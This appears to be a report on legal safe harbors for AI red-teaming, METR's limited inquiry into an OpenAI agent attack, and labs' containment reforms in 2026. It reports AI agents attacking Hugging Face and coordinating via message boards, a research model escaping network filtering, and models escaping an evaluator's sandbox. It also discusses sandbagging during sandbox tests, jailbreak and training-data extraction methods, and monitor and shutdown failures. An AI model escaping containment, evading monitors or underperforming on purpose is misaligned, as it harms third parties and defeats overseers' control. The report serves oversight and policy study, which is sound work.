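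A bounty alone doesn't protect the researcher. The company may decide afterwards that the researcher went too far, and its lawyers can use the report as evidence. A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules. The rules typically list the systems a researcher may attack, limit how much customer data the researcher may look at, and give the company time to fix the flaws. In return, the company authorizes the testing in advance. This authorization has legal force because hacking laws depend on whether the owner gave permission. A penetration tester gets permission in a signed contract, whereas a safe harbor extends it to anyone who follows the rules. If Plumtree Bakery published a safe harbor, a customer could test its order form without phoning the owner first.

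In 2017 Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher, found that the drone maker DJI had exposed the keys to servers holding customers' flight logs and identity documents. DJI had recently announced a bounty and offered him $30,000. It then sent him a contract that, in his view, would have restricted what he could say about his work without protecting him from a lawsuit. During the negotiations, DJI's lawyers raised the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in a letter. Finisterre gave up the money and published his account. The next year the file-storage company Dropbox promised not to sue researchers who followed its rules, and invited other companies to copy the wording.

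### The legal risk of attacking a model

In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), including Bruce Schneier, examined how the CFAA might apply to people who attack machine learning systems for research. They imagined a customer of an image recognition service who had agreed to terms, based on Google's, that forbade reverse engineering and disrupting the service.

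A customer has permission to use the system, so the question is often whether an attack "exceeds authorized access". Regional appeals courts in the United States disagreed about whether breaking the terms of service could be enough or whether the customer also had to get around a technical barrier. A separate part of the law forbids deliberately damaging a computer by sending it code or commands.

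The table gives the paper's conclusions. It combines two attacks on training data for which the results were the same.

| Attack | Access offense, if terms count | Access offense, if only barriers count | Damage offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering an input so that the model misreads it | No | No | No |
| Copying a model by sending it many queries | Possible | No | No |
| Inferring private facts about the training data | Possible | No | No |
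| Making a model do a different job | Yes | No | Yes |
| Corrupting the data a model learns from | Possible | No | Yes |
| Tampering with a model that others download | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting ordinary software around the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would take the narrower view of access, and in June 2021 it largely did. In *Van Buren v. United States*, the justices decided that a police officer who looked up a license plate for money did not exceed his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database. A researcher who only sends queries therefore faces less legal risk than in 2020. But the justices did not decide whether a contract, as well as a technical barrier, can limit access.

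The paper predates modern chatbots, so it doesn't cover jailbreaks, probably the most common test that outsiders now run. A jailbreak resembles altering an input, which the paper considers legal, because a customer sends an odd request and gets an answer the company didn't want to give. It also resembles making a model do a different job, which the paper counts as damage because it impairs the system's "integrity". It's doubtful that a jailbreak does such damage, because the model is unchanged and the next customer won't notice anything. A prosecutor might still argue that the researcher broke through a technical barrier, the safety filter.

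Few jailbreakers acting in good faith are likely to be prosecuted, given the Justice Department's policy on security research. They have more to fear from the AI company's contract and its control over their accounts. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office refused to give researchers an exemption from the law against breaking digital locks, partly because it thought they were hindered by account bans and terms of service, not by that law.

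Siva Kumar and colleagues call sweeping terms of service "a legalistic form of security theater". Criminals ignore the terms, while honest researchers read them and may drop the project.

### A safe harbor for AI

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre of MIT and more than 20 coauthors proposed protections for outside researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. More than 350 people signed a letter supporting the idea. The proposed legal safe harbor resembles the one in software security, but it would also cover research on questions such as whether a model is biased or gives dangerous advice.

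They also wanted a technical safe harbor, a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts. People who study a web browser rarely need one, because the vendor can't take away the copy on their own machine. People who study ChatGPT work through an account, and asking a chatbot for hundreds of forbidden things is likely to get that account closed. Around the end of 2023, the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of film stills. Midjourney banned him, and banned him again when he opened new accounts.

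One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or another trusted body could vet people in advance, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Vetting is easier for the company, but it favors people affiliated with an institution. Southen, an independent artist, would have had to rely on an appeal, which comes after the work has stopped.

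In March 2025 Longpre and a larger group, including security specialists and lawyers, published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, with rules of conduct for the people looking for them. They wanted AI companies to run disclosure programs that covered many kinds of flaw and included a safe harbor. They also called for a shared system to send each report to every affected company.

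Outsiders need protection even after a company has responded to a report. In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Afterwards, some users who tried the prompt got a warning that it might violate OpenAI's terms, so anyone who wanted to check the repair thoroughly had to consider whether they might lose their account.

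The 2025 proposal's weakness is its breadth. A company and an outsider can usually agree on whether a password has leaked, but they may not agree on whether an answer was politically slanted. The staff of a program that accepts both kinds of report will spend much of their time arguing about the second. A standard form makes the reports easier to sort, but it won't settle those arguments.

### What the labs protect

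The labs have adopted the legal safe harbor mainly for ordinary security research. OpenAI's disclosure policy treats testing within its rules as authorized. After seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, the company extended its protection to academic research on model safety. It asks researchers to keep a flaw confidential until its security team agrees to publication, and it aims to give that agreement within 90 days.

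Anthropic has also promised not to sue people who follow its security rules. But when Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies in 2024, Anthropic and Meta each reserved the sole right to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. This seriously weakens the promise, because researchers need it most when they have angered the company, which is then a poor judge of their motives.

In October 2025 Google opened a bounty program specifically for its AI products, with base rewards of up to $20,000. It pays for attacks that make an assistant act against its user, for example by unlocking the user's front door or leaking private email. It excludes jailbreaks, which Google asks people to report through the product's feedback button.

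Researchers who find jailbreaks often have to choose between getting paid and publishing, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties come with secrecy agreements. A company has good reason to suppress a working method for getting weapons advice from its model, but much less reason to suppress the fact that someone found one, how long the fix took, or whether the company replied to the researcher.

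### Six days at OpenAI

A safe harbor helps people test a product they can already access, but it does little for someone investigating an accident inside a lab. After the attack on Hugging Face, the agents' transcripts and their main message board were on OpenAI's machines, so outsiders couldn't examine them unless OpenAI invited them to.

On July 28, METR published its own view of how such an inquiry should work. It wanted independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least to review them in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. On July 29, METR agreed to terms with OpenAI for a much smaller inquiry.

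| What METR wanted for a full inquiry | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that carried out most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI had found by keyword search, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, since the effects of training were out of scope |
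| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI set the period they would examine, June 26 to July 13, which left out the message boards that agents had used in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled ones METR had already published. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behavior. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

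METR took no payment, as is its usual policy, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyze the transcripts. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, though it agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms. It limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI had included more than 100, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR made corrections and changed the emphasis and tone. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

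Critics said the investigation was not independent because OpenAI had chosen the dates, could cut the text, and would decide whether to invite METR back after the next accident. Some wanted an equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes without needing the airline's invitation.

The investigators conceded part of the charge in a footnote. They knew that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their substantive claims and stressed that OpenAI had been forthcoming. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data each time.

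The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the message board, was a stage of a large project. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of a leading agent that had helped organize hundreds of others. If they had stopped after two days, their report would have contained a basic error about who was running the operation.

The finished report also contradicts OpenAI about what the agents were looking for, so the right to redact didn't keep METR from disagreeing with the company. The restrictions on what METR could ask did more harm. A security engineer would want to know why the on-call staff let the run continue on June 27, but no outsider had a mandate to find out. METR also didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims.

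Security practice is an imperfect model here. A company that suffers a breach usually hires a forensic firm, then keeps the findings private, often on its lawyers' advice. METR's terms were generous by comparison. A better precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that reviewed major breaches until the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. In 2024 it reported on how hackers linked to China had read American officials' email by breaking into Microsoft's systems. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and criticized the company for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the breach on its website for months. Like METR, the board couldn't compel anyone to give evidence. But it could investigate Microsoft's conduct and check its public statements, which METR had agreed not to do at OpenAI.

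### The dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain what they had done.

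Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company had given him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to a letter from the three researchers, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three of them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. ABC News does not report whether Wang or Balesni had any dealings with METR.

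These accounts may be compatible, since an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still tell the evaluator something that company policy forbids. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was enforcing a reasonable rule or punishing candor without knowing what Korbak told METR. OpenAI's refusal to be specific may protect the researchers' privacy or the company's secrets, but it also leaves the remaining staff to guess what is allowed.

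That uncertainty could damage the next inquiry, whoever is right. METR had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so it relied on employees to explain how they had assembled the data and to fetch more. Employees who are unsure what they are allowed to say will sensibly say less. In their letter, the three researchers warned of this kind of chilling effect and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

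The law gives such employees little help. California's SB 53 protects certain lab employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but a private evaluator like METR is neither. A lab could partly fill this gap by listing in a written agreement the subjects that staff may discuss with investigators and promising not to punish them for doing so. The agreement would also make a real breach of confidence easier to prove.

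### The security objection to wider access

Giving outsiders access to a model also gives attackers another way to reach it. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, examined this problem two months before the summer's disclosures. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on workshops and interviews with 39 experts. Google, which has an interest in how much access labs have to give, supported the project. But evaluators also took part, including METR's Charles Foster, whom RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* lists as a member.

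The access most useful to an evaluator is also the most useful to a thief. Black-box access only lets an evaluator send queries and read the answers, while white-box access also lets them inspect the model's internal workings, including its weights, the numbers set during training. This makes it easier to find out why a model behaves as it does, but anyone who copies the weights has the model. An attacker who can change them could remove the safeguards or plant hidden behavior. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as high risk in four of their eight categories, more than any other type of access.

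Security engineers see some risk even in black-box access, because a competitor can train an imitation on a model's answers. An evaluator's results are also sensitive, since a list of successful jailbreaks would save an attacker a lot of work. If an intruder steals an evaluator's login, or the lab forgets to cancel it when the project ends, every other risk gets worse.

Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of these threats are hypothetical. Only one of the main examples they give for their eight categories involves a lab sharing a model with outside researchers. In early 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone soon put the full model on a file-sharing network. Most of the other examples have nothing to do with evaluation, including a former Google employee accused of stealing trade secrets and a criminal who used Claude to develop ransomware.

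A more recent case strengthens the objection. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group reached Claude Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor. This happened the day Anthropic announced it was restricting the model to selected partners. According to the newsletter, the labs' general security is designed to stop criminals and insiders but not well-resourced states. A foreign intelligence service may therefore not need to go through an evaluator.

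The RUSI report concentrates on people who steal, misuse or accidentally expose a model, and mostly sets aside the possibility that the model itself misbehaves. None of its categories covers a model that gets out through an evaluator's network and attacks a third party, which happened at Irregular, one of the evaluators the report describes. A lab that followed the report's advice perfectly might have protected its weights without stopping its model from deleting somebody's account.

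Hurel and colleagues want labs to match controls to the access they give outsiders, rather than keep outsiders out. These controls include logins that expire automatically, physical security keys, recorded sessions and protected environments from which nobody can export the weights. The lab would be responsible for all the technical controls, and the lab and the evaluator would share responsibility for most of the others. The suggested contracts include a safe harbor for good-faith research. Many of these measures are routine in security, and none requires a scientific breakthrough.

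The European code of practice already commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but there is no agreement on how much is sufficient. The METR inquiry shows that a lab can give outsiders considerable access without handing over its secrets. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises and never used the research model, and OpenAI could check their draft for confidential material. Those precautions answer most of the security objection, so it is unclear why OpenAI also needed to choose which weeks the investigators could examine and to put its own response to the alarm off limits.

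## Which security practices AI labs have adopted and resisted

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI responded to the summer's accidents by promising to run their tests more the way security engineers would. Most of what outsiders know about these reforms comes from the three organizations. Besides the incident reports, the main sources are OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18).

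An announcement shows what an organization intends. Better evidence of what it does comes from later accidents that test the new control, and from results it would probably have preferred not to publish. In the table, "adopted" means that OpenAI and Anthropic both say they use the practice in their riskiest work. "In part" means that important pieces are missing, unfinished or known to have failed.

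| Practice | Status | Before July 2026 | Announced since | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network access denied by default | Adopted | Anthropic on its own clusters but not at Irregular; OpenAI, except for a package server; AISI in its other tests | OpenAI trains offline; Anthropic requires it for hacking tests, with exceptions; AISI staff must justify access | Little, unless a model gets out |
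| Several independent layers | In part | Anthropic's evaluations relied largely on one; OpenAI's layers shared a weak point | Separate network controls at OpenAI; stronger isolation and live blocking at Anthropic; finer network controls at AISI | Little |
| Written scope | In part | Missing from Anthropic's affected tests; incomplete at AISI; OpenAI told agents which flaw to use | Anthropic requires it in every hacking prompt; OpenAI sets conditions on prompts for restarted tests; AISI is adding checks on its tasks | A lot, if the lab publishes its prompts |
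| Live monitoring | Adopted | Patchy at OpenAI and Anthropic; only general security monitoring at AISI | OpenAI covers all internal use with tools; Anthropic can block actions in hacking tests; AISI is introducing it | OpenAI's account of one alert in September |
| Attacking one's own sandbox | Adopted | Anthropic since Mythos Preview; OpenAI through ordinary security testing | Both use their own models as attackers | OpenAI's published findings |
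| Emergency shutdown | In part | Nothing stopped the summer's runs automatically | OpenAI can halt a model within 35 seconds of an instruction; Anthropic's monitor can end a task | Little; OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September |
| A person able to stop the experiment | In part | OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue in June; Anthropic undid three days of training in February | OpenAI's teams should pause a run if they can't rule out danger within 30 minutes | OpenAI's account of one slow stop in September |
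| Blameless postmortems | In part | OpenAI and Anthropic explained product failures | All three published incident reports | Victims can confirm or dispute some facts |
| Vendor checks | In part | Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access | Anthropic has rules for evaluators; OpenAI removed the package server | Evaluators know whether they comply, but the public doesn't |
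| Outside audit | In part, with resistance | By invitation | Evaluators inside Anthropic; four outside evaluators at OpenAI | Whatever the lab's terms allow |

### Closing the network

Anthropic had this practice before July but failed to extend it to its contractor. In early April, its security team began a company-wide effort to improve security. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. But Anthropic admits that the work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

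Anthropic now asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to run those tests without internet access. The test sandbox may connect only to the model, and the tester has to verify this before each evaluation.

OpenAI tightened its rules in stages. After tracing the July attack to its agents, OpenAI blocked all outgoing connections from the affected research environment and later removed the package server. Its August plan still allowed live web pages to be fetched for some research, case by case. By November, the company was training its models with no live internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

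AISI and Anthropic have openly declined to make the ban on connecting tests to the internet absolute. AISI wants to keep its tests realistic, so its staff may still connect one if they can justify it. Anthropic will consider an exception if it and the tester can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its scope. Anthropic's condition is better, because a tester can have a good reason to connect a model but no way to stop it. AISI is building finer network controls, which should narrow the difference.

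### What the monitors cover

Before July, OpenAI and Anthropic both monitored some of their models' activity, but this monitoring did not cover most of the tests that went wrong. OpenAI mainly monitored its internal coding agents and the training runs it thought riskiest. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

OpenAI's written policy had a similar gap. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in force in May 2026, addressed the risk that released models would evade oversight, but it covered internal models for this risk only in some cases. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal.

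By August 18, OpenAI required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts). It had concluded on August 7 that its upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability, so it extended the requirement to any use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring needed about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored activity, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to look careful.

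Anthropic's monitor for hacking evaluations can block an action before the model carries it out, end the task and alert a person, but outsiders have only Anthropic's own account of how well it works. OpenAI's system in August relied more on people responding to an alert, and they can respond too late. AISI has promised live monitoring that can flag or block actions.

Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and built a similar monitor for them. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed human review.

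### The escape of September 20

OpenAI's new controls soon failed. In August, the company had written that it designed them so that one compromised workload or service would not by itself open a way to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20, an internal research model that was trying to answer a research question found a gap in the network filtering and used it to contact an outside chatbot.

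Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, judged the August upgrades insufficient. That is hard to dispute for containment, since one configuration error was enough to give the model limited internet access. OpenAI could reply that it had only started implementing its stronger requirements in August. Its monitoring system also worked as a backup, raising an alert within 15 minutes that a person acknowledged three minutes later.

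The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under OpenAI's August rules, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The run went on for about two hours longer than the 30-minute window. The staff may have assumed that the shutdown had worked.

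eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* had reported that under this rule OpenAI would halt a flagged process "immediately" after the 30 minutes. OpenAI's own wording, that teams are "expected to pause", leaves more room for delay. The company was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered an alert, and on defining who has the authority to pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

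Even so, OpenAI responded much faster than in June. Its staff stopped the run the same day, and the company then suspended training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools until October 1. It decided not to resume training the model that had got out, and instead planned a new run with better alignment training.

During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Outsiders could see that the model hadn't been released, but they had no comparable way to confirm that the training clusters were idle.

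OpenAI's November rules address the shutdown failure. EconoTimes reports that a system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the output of frontier research models also stops. Security engineers call this failing closed, and prefer it because an attacker or a model gains nothing by breaking the control.

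The 35 seconds start at the instruction, so they don't include the time to notice a problem and decide to act. OpenAI now also pauses the work automatically if a frontier research model reaches the internet. That is the step that failed in September, so testing it independently would be more useful than halting faster.

### Attacking one's own sandbox

Both companies now instruct their own models to try to break out of their sandboxes, so that they can find weaknesses before an escape could affect someone else's network. Anthropic has done this since it developed Mythos Preview, and it has extended the attacks to the software that runs its virtual machines. It also searched the transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources, but it did find misconfigurations that models had used.

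The best evidence that a lab uses this practice comes from OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23. OpenAI had its strongest models attack its new offline training environments. The findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI would have had little reason to publish these findings if it had wanted only publicity. As of November, it still did not claim that its sandboxes were impossible to breach.

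Anthropic wants outside testers to follow the same procedure. They should first have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration, then tell it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic also asks for close human supervision, no internet access and, ideally, a second sandbox around the first.

The procedure is sensible, but its result depends on how hard the attacking model tries. A model that makes little effort, or hides what it can do, will make a weak sandbox look strong. Many of the summer's worst actions also came after hours of work on a task the model couldn't finish, and a short trial may not bring out the same persistence. Anthropic also recommends testing at length, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

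### Rules for outside testers

Anthropic's rules for its evaluators are the most specific attempt by any of the three organizations to deal with vendors. They also require a written scope in every prompt, which must name the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits, and must phrase these limits as instructions rather than as claims about the environment. A monitor given this scope must watch the run, alert a person to any violation and end the exercise.

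Testers also have to confirm that someone could solve the challenge in principle. The benchmark that OpenAI's agents worked on in July would have failed that check, and so would some of AISI's prompts. AISI is now adding checks to make sure agents can solve its tasks by the intended route.

For the Plumtree Bakery exercise, the tester would check that the order form leads to the flag and that neither machine can reach the internet. The prompt would forbid the player from accessing anything except the staff laptop and the office server. If the player tried to contact a real bakery, the monitor would end the game.

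Anthropic resumed outside hacking evaluations with these practices in place and says it follows them internally. Evaluators can tell whether they have complied, and Anthropic can refuse to supply models to those that haven't, but the public can't see the sandboxes or prompts. The rules apply only to work with Anthropic models with reduced hacking safeguards. Trajectory Labs still gave its agents an impossible task in October, whether or not it had agreed to any such rules.

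This arrangement is somewhat awkward because the company under examination sets conditions for its examiners. Anthropic's wording would cover a government body such as AISI when it tests an unreleased model. These particular conditions are reasonable, and AISI has adopted similar ones for itself. But a lab could later use the same power to exclude a test it disliked, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether its objection was about safety or commercial interests.

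OpenAI's August plan has no equivalent rules for outside testers, although OpenAI had also run into trouble at Irregular. The plan's measures for vendors mainly concern their software inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI promises to isolate, restrict or replace services that could let an agent bypass the main barriers, and to search such software for flaws.

### Postmortems without blame

A blameless postmortem explains how an organization's systems and routines let a mistake happen, instead of looking for someone to punish. John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy popularized the term among software engineers in 2012. Supporters argue that people who fear punishment will hide what they know, and that an engineer's bad decision usually looked sensible at the time, so a good postmortem should explain why.

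AI labs had already published explanations of failures in their products. In 2025, OpenAI explained how an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and Anthropic traced a drop in the quality of Claude's answers to three bugs. In 2026, they and AISI did the same for accidents in testing.

OpenAI's August report is blameless in that it names no one on the staff. But it doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought it was right to let the run continue on June 27. OpenAI wrote that it was still examining the practices that had shaped its response, so the explanation may be missing because the inquiry was unfinished.

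OpenAI also appears to have explained far fewer accidents than it has reportedly counted. On November 16, California sued the company for public nuisance and unfair competition. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior, fewer than a quarter as many, though the two counts may use different definitions.

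OpenAI says employees can now propose that it publicly disclose a safety incident. If they disagree about disclosure, the question goes to the company's Safety Advisory Group. That is better than leaving the decision to whoever ran the experiment, but the group consists of OpenAI's own leaders and only advises management on other safety decisions.

### Outside audit

AI labs have most clearly resisted letting outsiders examine them on terms the labs don't set. According to the California complaint, OpenAI refused to give state investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The lawyers say the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. They also allege that it broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite signs that its safeguards were too weak.

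These are one side's allegations, and companies often contest the breadth of a subpoena. The complaint is also imprecise in places. It says OpenAI claimed to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's August timeline, its staff traced the attack from an internal alert. Still, if the complaint describes the subpoena responses accurately, they were open refusals rather than silence, which fits the narrow terms on which OpenAI let METR in.

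OpenAI has been more willing to work with outsiders it chooses. It hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to check key findings of its investigation. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before a release. How much this adds will depend on whether the evaluators can inspect the test environment or only the model's behavior inside it, since someone evaluating only the model could easily miss a badly configured package server.

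Anthropic has gone further, at least in principle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access. They can notice things that a visitor with a list of agreed questions would miss. But Anthropic gives this access voluntarily, and Amodei wants legislation to require it of frontier labs, along with other measures. In August, Anthropic and AISI also announced plans for METR to review their incidents.

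### Delays to whole projects

Stopping development is a much larger commitment than stopping one test, because a lab that stops one test can continue the rest of its research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the "Critical" level, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. In the policy, OpenAI also promises to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would be adequate, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. The promise is weaker than it may seem, because a company can specify a standard before meeting it.

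OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical from August 7. Some of the model's training and evaluations met the new security requirements and went ahead, but a significant number stayed paused. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run on hold.

Anthropic had interrupted its work before the summer for less dramatic reasons. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing to an imaginary reviewer in its code comments. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. Both interruptions were mainly about training quality, but they show that the company could stop valuable work before an outsider complained.

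Anthropic's latest delay is longer. It moved the first main stage of training for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks, to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

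Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

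The six-week delay could still matter a lot for containment, even if it barely affects when the next dangerous capability arrives, because a security team can rebuild a network in that time. But until Anthropic describes what it changed, outsiders can't judge the improvement that was supposed to justify the delay.

### Other labs and shared standards

The table has no information about Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Moonshot AI, but that isn't evidence that they rejected these practices. Google's and Meta's models had also gotten out of Irregular's environments, so those two companies had the same immediate reason as Anthropic to check their vendor. If Irregular rebuilt its environments to satisfy Anthropic, its other customers would probably benefit too.

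The only open refusal among these companies came before the accidents, in July 2025, when Meta announced that it would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, citing legal uncertainty. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. A company that declines to sign can still admit outside evaluators and report its accidents.

Moonshot AI lets anyone download its Kimi models, so researchers can examine them without asking for an account or a safe harbor. Having the weights doesn't help researchers find out how Moonshot contains a model during its own tests, or whether any accidents have occurred.

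Governments and companies have begun to write shared rules, but most are still advice or proposals. Amodei says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators, and that the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The Australian guidance on testing environments is also advisory.

OpenAI supports stronger security requirements for the whole industry. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for common security standards and called on governments to require AI developers to secure the systems they control. OpenAI has also backed two California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, and says it will work with other labs on voluntary standards in the meantime. This support seems inconsistent with the state's account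 of how OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas, though a company may sincerely want a general rule and still fight an investigation of itself.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that labs should have to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. An outside auditor could also use this document. Ideally it would be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI required each model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

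The California lawsuit could produce something more enforceable, because the state is asking for a court order that would require safeguards, though the order would bind only OpenAI. A judge might then have to hear evidence from both sides and decide what counts as adequate containment, and OpenAI could be penalized for falling short.

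## Why some security practices took hold and others did not

By November, OpenAI and Anthropic had cut most of their riskiest work off from the internet and were monitoring it live, but each company still chose which outsiders could examine it and on what terms. Neither has fully explained why it lacked such precautions before July, even though many of them were cheap and decades old. Observers have blamed the demands of measurement, commercial competition, researchers' training, a mistaken idea of the threat, the fact that strangers bore the harm, and weak laws.

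More than one of these explanations may be right, but each still has to predict something, such as which precautions would be missing or what sort of organization would lack them. The simplest ones don't easily explain AISI, which sells no models but made similar choices, or security firms, whose own hacking agents have also broken out.

### Measuring a model at full strength

If researchers omit precautions because these would hide what they want to measure, they are likely to resist precautions that lower a model's score and accept those that don't affect it.

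OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all switched off the filters for their hacking tests. Even after the accidents, Anthropic continued to give outside testers models with reduced safeguards, because testing filtered models would give inaccurate results.

The demands of measurement explain network access less well. AISI gave agents internet access partly so that they could download tools. But according to the security company NeuralTrust, an agent could technically have solved either of AISI's two cyber ranges without it. AISI could reply that a solvable test isn't necessarily a realistic one, though it could have put copies of the tools inside the sandbox. At Irregular, Anthropic had wanted no connection at all, so measurement can't explain why there was one.

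The companies have since found that they can do much of their work without live internet access. According to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's most advanced models now browse a stored copy of the web during training, and Anthropic cut live access for all its internal evaluations on October 9. OpenAI can't yet isolate its tests completely because they need some outside connections to run and to let staff watch them.

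Concern for measurement doesn't explain why monitoring failed to take hold. Watching a run without interfering doesn't change the score, and a researcher who cared only about measurement would have wanted a monitor, since a model that finds the answers online also spoils the test. Yet nobody was watching AISI's runs live, and Anthropic says live monitoring would have helped catch its own incidents sooner.

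### The price in research speed

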